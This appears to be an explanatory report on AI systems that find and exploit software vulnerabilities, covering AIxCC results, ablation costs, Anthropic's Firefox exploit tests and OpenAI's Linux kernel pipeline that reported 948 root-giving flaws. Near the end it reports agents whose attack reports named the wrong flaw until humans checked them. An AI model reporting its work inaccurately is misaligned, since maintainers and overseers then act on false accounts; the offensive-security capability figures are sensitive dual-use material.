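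Removing one component at a time can still misjudge what each contributes when two components do the same job. In the ticket library, either a valid seed or a dictionary containing TKT2 gets the fuzzer past the opening characters. If the researchers remove only one, the other still gets the fuzzer through, so each looks useless. If they remove both, the fuzzer gets stuck.

Testing every combination of components would solve this problem, but the number of versions doubles with each component. This table assumes a system with five removable components, three runs on each of the final's 48 projects, and Code-Augur's average cost of about $45 per run:

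| Design | Versions | Runs | Model fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system, then each component removed in turn | 6 | 864 | about $39,000 |
| Every combination of components | 32 | 4,608 | about $209,000 |

The cheaper design would cost less than one team's model budget for the final. These estimates exclude computing, engineers' time and expert review of patches, and they assume that every version costs the same to run.

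Harder flaws would make the results more informative, since both the simple agent and the elaborate system came close to the maximum on many AIxCC tasks. Zhang and colleagues recommend that organizers of future competitions log intermediate results and decisions, so that researchers can later find out why a system failed. They also suggest that organizers enter simple baseline systems. If a baseline had run ordinary fuzzing during the final, under the same conditions as the teams, researchers would have had less need to reconstruct the comparison in a laboratory.

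### When the whole system understates the model

In the final, competing systems also missed flaws that a plain fuzzer found, mostly because of faults in parts other than their language models. Someone who judged the models by one of these systems would have underestimated their ability.

In two cases tested by Luo and colleagues, the result changed when the set-up did. Atlantis did no useful work on the POI tasks in the final, but the later version, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, found three of the five flaws planted in the POI full scan. Only Buttercup correctly handled the integer overflow in dav1d in the final, but all three systems in the 2026 test found it with at least one of their two models. Newer models may have helped in both cases, but an outage or a missing sanitizer is unrelated to how well a model understands code.

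A system's score is therefore a lower bound on what its model can do. A better estimate counts every flaw that at least one of several set-ups solved. The finalists together found 54 injected vulnerabilities, while Atlantis, the best of them, found at most 43.

Using more set-ups also means making more attempts, so the combined total should be reported with the combined cost. The seven systems together found the 54 vulnerabilities and cost $355,000 to run. A defender who could afford only one system could not expect the same result.

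### Harnesses, sanitizers and working attacks

The scored tasks came with harnesses and sanitizers, but much other software has neither. A system that did well in the final might do much worse on such software, because it would first have to find a way to run the code and decide what counts as a failure.

Luo and colleagues provide some evidence about this harder situation. They ran Code-Augur on seven open-source projects without giving it a harness. They also counted logic flaws, which sanitizers generally miss, such as a way to bypass a server's rule about who may connect. Code-Augur found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities, and the maintainers had fixed or confirmed 16 of them when the paper appeared. Half of the 22 were in one project, the satellite-navigation software gpsd.

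The researchers read each report, traced the problem through the source code and judged whether the behaviour went against the developers' intentions. In AIxCC, sanitizers had done this part of the work. The results don't show how the agent would have performed without the researchers' checks.

A PoV is also far from an attack. It shows that the program fails, but an attacker usually needs the program to do something useful to them, such as run a command, and modern software has protections against this. Sheng and colleagues therefore go too far when they call a PoV concrete evidence that someone can exploit the vulnerability.

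Anthropic measured this step in 2026 with flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed. Its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found the flaws itself, but turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times and got partway in another 29. A model's ability to find flaws was therefore a poor guide to its ability to exploit them, though the gap narrowed quickly from one model to the next. AIxCC did not test the ability to exploit flaws, so its scores can't be used to estimate it.

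### How much machinery newer models need

Theori designed RoboDuck so that agents did most of the work, and its FreeRDP PoV did not depend on fuzzing. But the agent still used a static analyser's warning, a harness and a debugger, so without conventional tools it would have had much less to work with.

Several examples from 2026 suggest that stronger models need less help searching for vulnerabilities. InfoQ (2026) reports that Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had found five confirmed vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel with Claude Code. In the same article, Ptacek argues that agents avoid both the false alarms of static analysers and the unexplained crashes that fuzzers produce, which can remain unresolved for months. An agent can form a hypothesis, try to confirm it and explain how an attacker's input would reach the flaw.

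*OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* (Fernholz) describes a case that involved even less preparation. Max Justicz, a startup founder and security hobbyist, told ChatGPT about a bug he had once found in a piece of software and asked it to look there for others as bad or worse. Within two hours, GPT-5.6 Sol had found a severe flaw in software used by Ubuntu, a Linux-based system. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw.

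Justicz didn't build a pipeline, but he chose the code, and his earlier find was a useful hint. He also spent about $5,000 on subscriptions and model use to find several such flaws. Failed attempts usually don't make the news, so successes like his show what is possible but not how often it works.

OpenAI's security agent also does not use fuzzing as a foundation. *Introducing Aardvark* describes the agent, since renamed Codex Security, as reading code, writing tests and using tools without relying on traditional program analysis. It still follows a fixed sequence of stages. It writes a threat model for the project and examines each code change against it. This replaces the conventional search for flaws, but the agent keeps an independent check by trying to trigger any suspected flaw in an isolated environment. A person then reviews the patch.

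Models can now also build some of the conventional tools. OpenAI's post on the Patch the Planet initiative describes how Trail of Bits engineers used GPT-5.5-Cyber to create a fuzzing lab with dozens of entry points, several builds of the software and new seeds. The engineers set the goals and refined the prompts, while the system used coverage data to decide where to expand and discarded weak findings. This took less than a day, and Trail of Bits estimates that building the lab by hand would have taken at least several weeks.

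A missing fuzzing harness is less of an obstacle to applying the AIxCC results elsewhere if a model can write one. But if a model writes its own harness during the test, the definition of the gain is harder to apply, because some people would credit the result to the model and others to the tools.

Better software around a model can also partly make up for a weaker model. Across the two benchmarks of Luo and colleagues, DeepSeek found 55 flaws when run in Claude Code and 100 when run in Code-Augur. The more expensive Claude model found 80 when run in Claude Code, at an average of $16.04 per audit, compared with $2.19 for DeepSeek in Code-Augur. Most of the difference came from additional flaws, so the doubts about how the researchers counted them apply here too.

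The researchers present this as an alternative for people without access to restricted models such as Mythos Preview. In one test, Code-Augur with DeepSeek took 2.25 hours and $1.39 to find a bug that Mythos Preview had originally discovered. However, they ran it on software they knew contained the bug. Someone searching for unknown bugs also has to pay for audits that find nothing.

Zhang and colleagues expect the next generation of systems to have simpler designs and work more independently, though they still see a need for conventional tools.

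### OpenAI's Linux pipeline

The largest example so far is OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel in mid-October 2026, which used an unreleased model. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, reports 948 flaws that would let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The table draws on Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) and The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026).

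| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Agents select code that matters for security and that ordinary users can reach | About 7% of the kernel |
| Other agents search this code for bugs | 2,308 candidates in 12 hours |
| Agents try to reproduce each candidate in an isolated virtual machine | 1,724 reproduced in 30 hours |
| Agents test whether an attacker could use the flaw | 948 distinct flaws that gave full control |
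| Agents write patches | A patch for each of the 948 |
| Security researchers review the attack, the patch and the severity | Hundreds of reports sent to maintainers so far |

The whole run cost $1,213,430 in model fees, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws. It had no separate fuzzing stage, although the agents may have run fuzzers themselves. Otherwise, the work followed an order familiar from AIxCC, with a broad search, then a filter, a test that runs the software, a patch and a check for duplicates.

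According to Help Net Security, OpenAI found that the difficult part was now deciding which candidates were reproducible, how serious they were and which the maintainers needed to see first, rather than discovering them. The agents produced 1,169 working attacks for the 948 flaws, so nearly a fifth of the attacks were repeats.

Running the software was not always enough to confirm a result. In an early run, the agents reported 200 successful attacks, but human reviewers found that 20 had used an unknown flaw instead of the one the agent was supposed to test. The reports linked these attacks to the wrong flaw, so a maintainer who fixed the reported flaw would have left the other open. OpenAI tightened the instructions and added an independent check that each attack used the right flaw.

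A stronger model seems to have improved the results a lot. ENTER.CO's *OpenAI* compares the October run with one in July that used GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Run | Flaws that gave full control | Model fees | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| July, GPT-5.6 Sol | 166 | $513,690 | about $3,090 |
| October, unreleased model | 948 | $1,213,430 | about $1,280 |

The October run found almost six times as many flaws for about 2.4 times the money. If OpenAI also improved the pipeline or searched different code, the model accounts for only part of the increase.

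Neither run measures what the model would have achieved alone, but the October figures show what the later stages contributed. The search produced a list of 2,308 suspected bugs, a quarter of which the agents could not reproduce. If the work had stopped after the search, OpenAI would not have known which ones those were.
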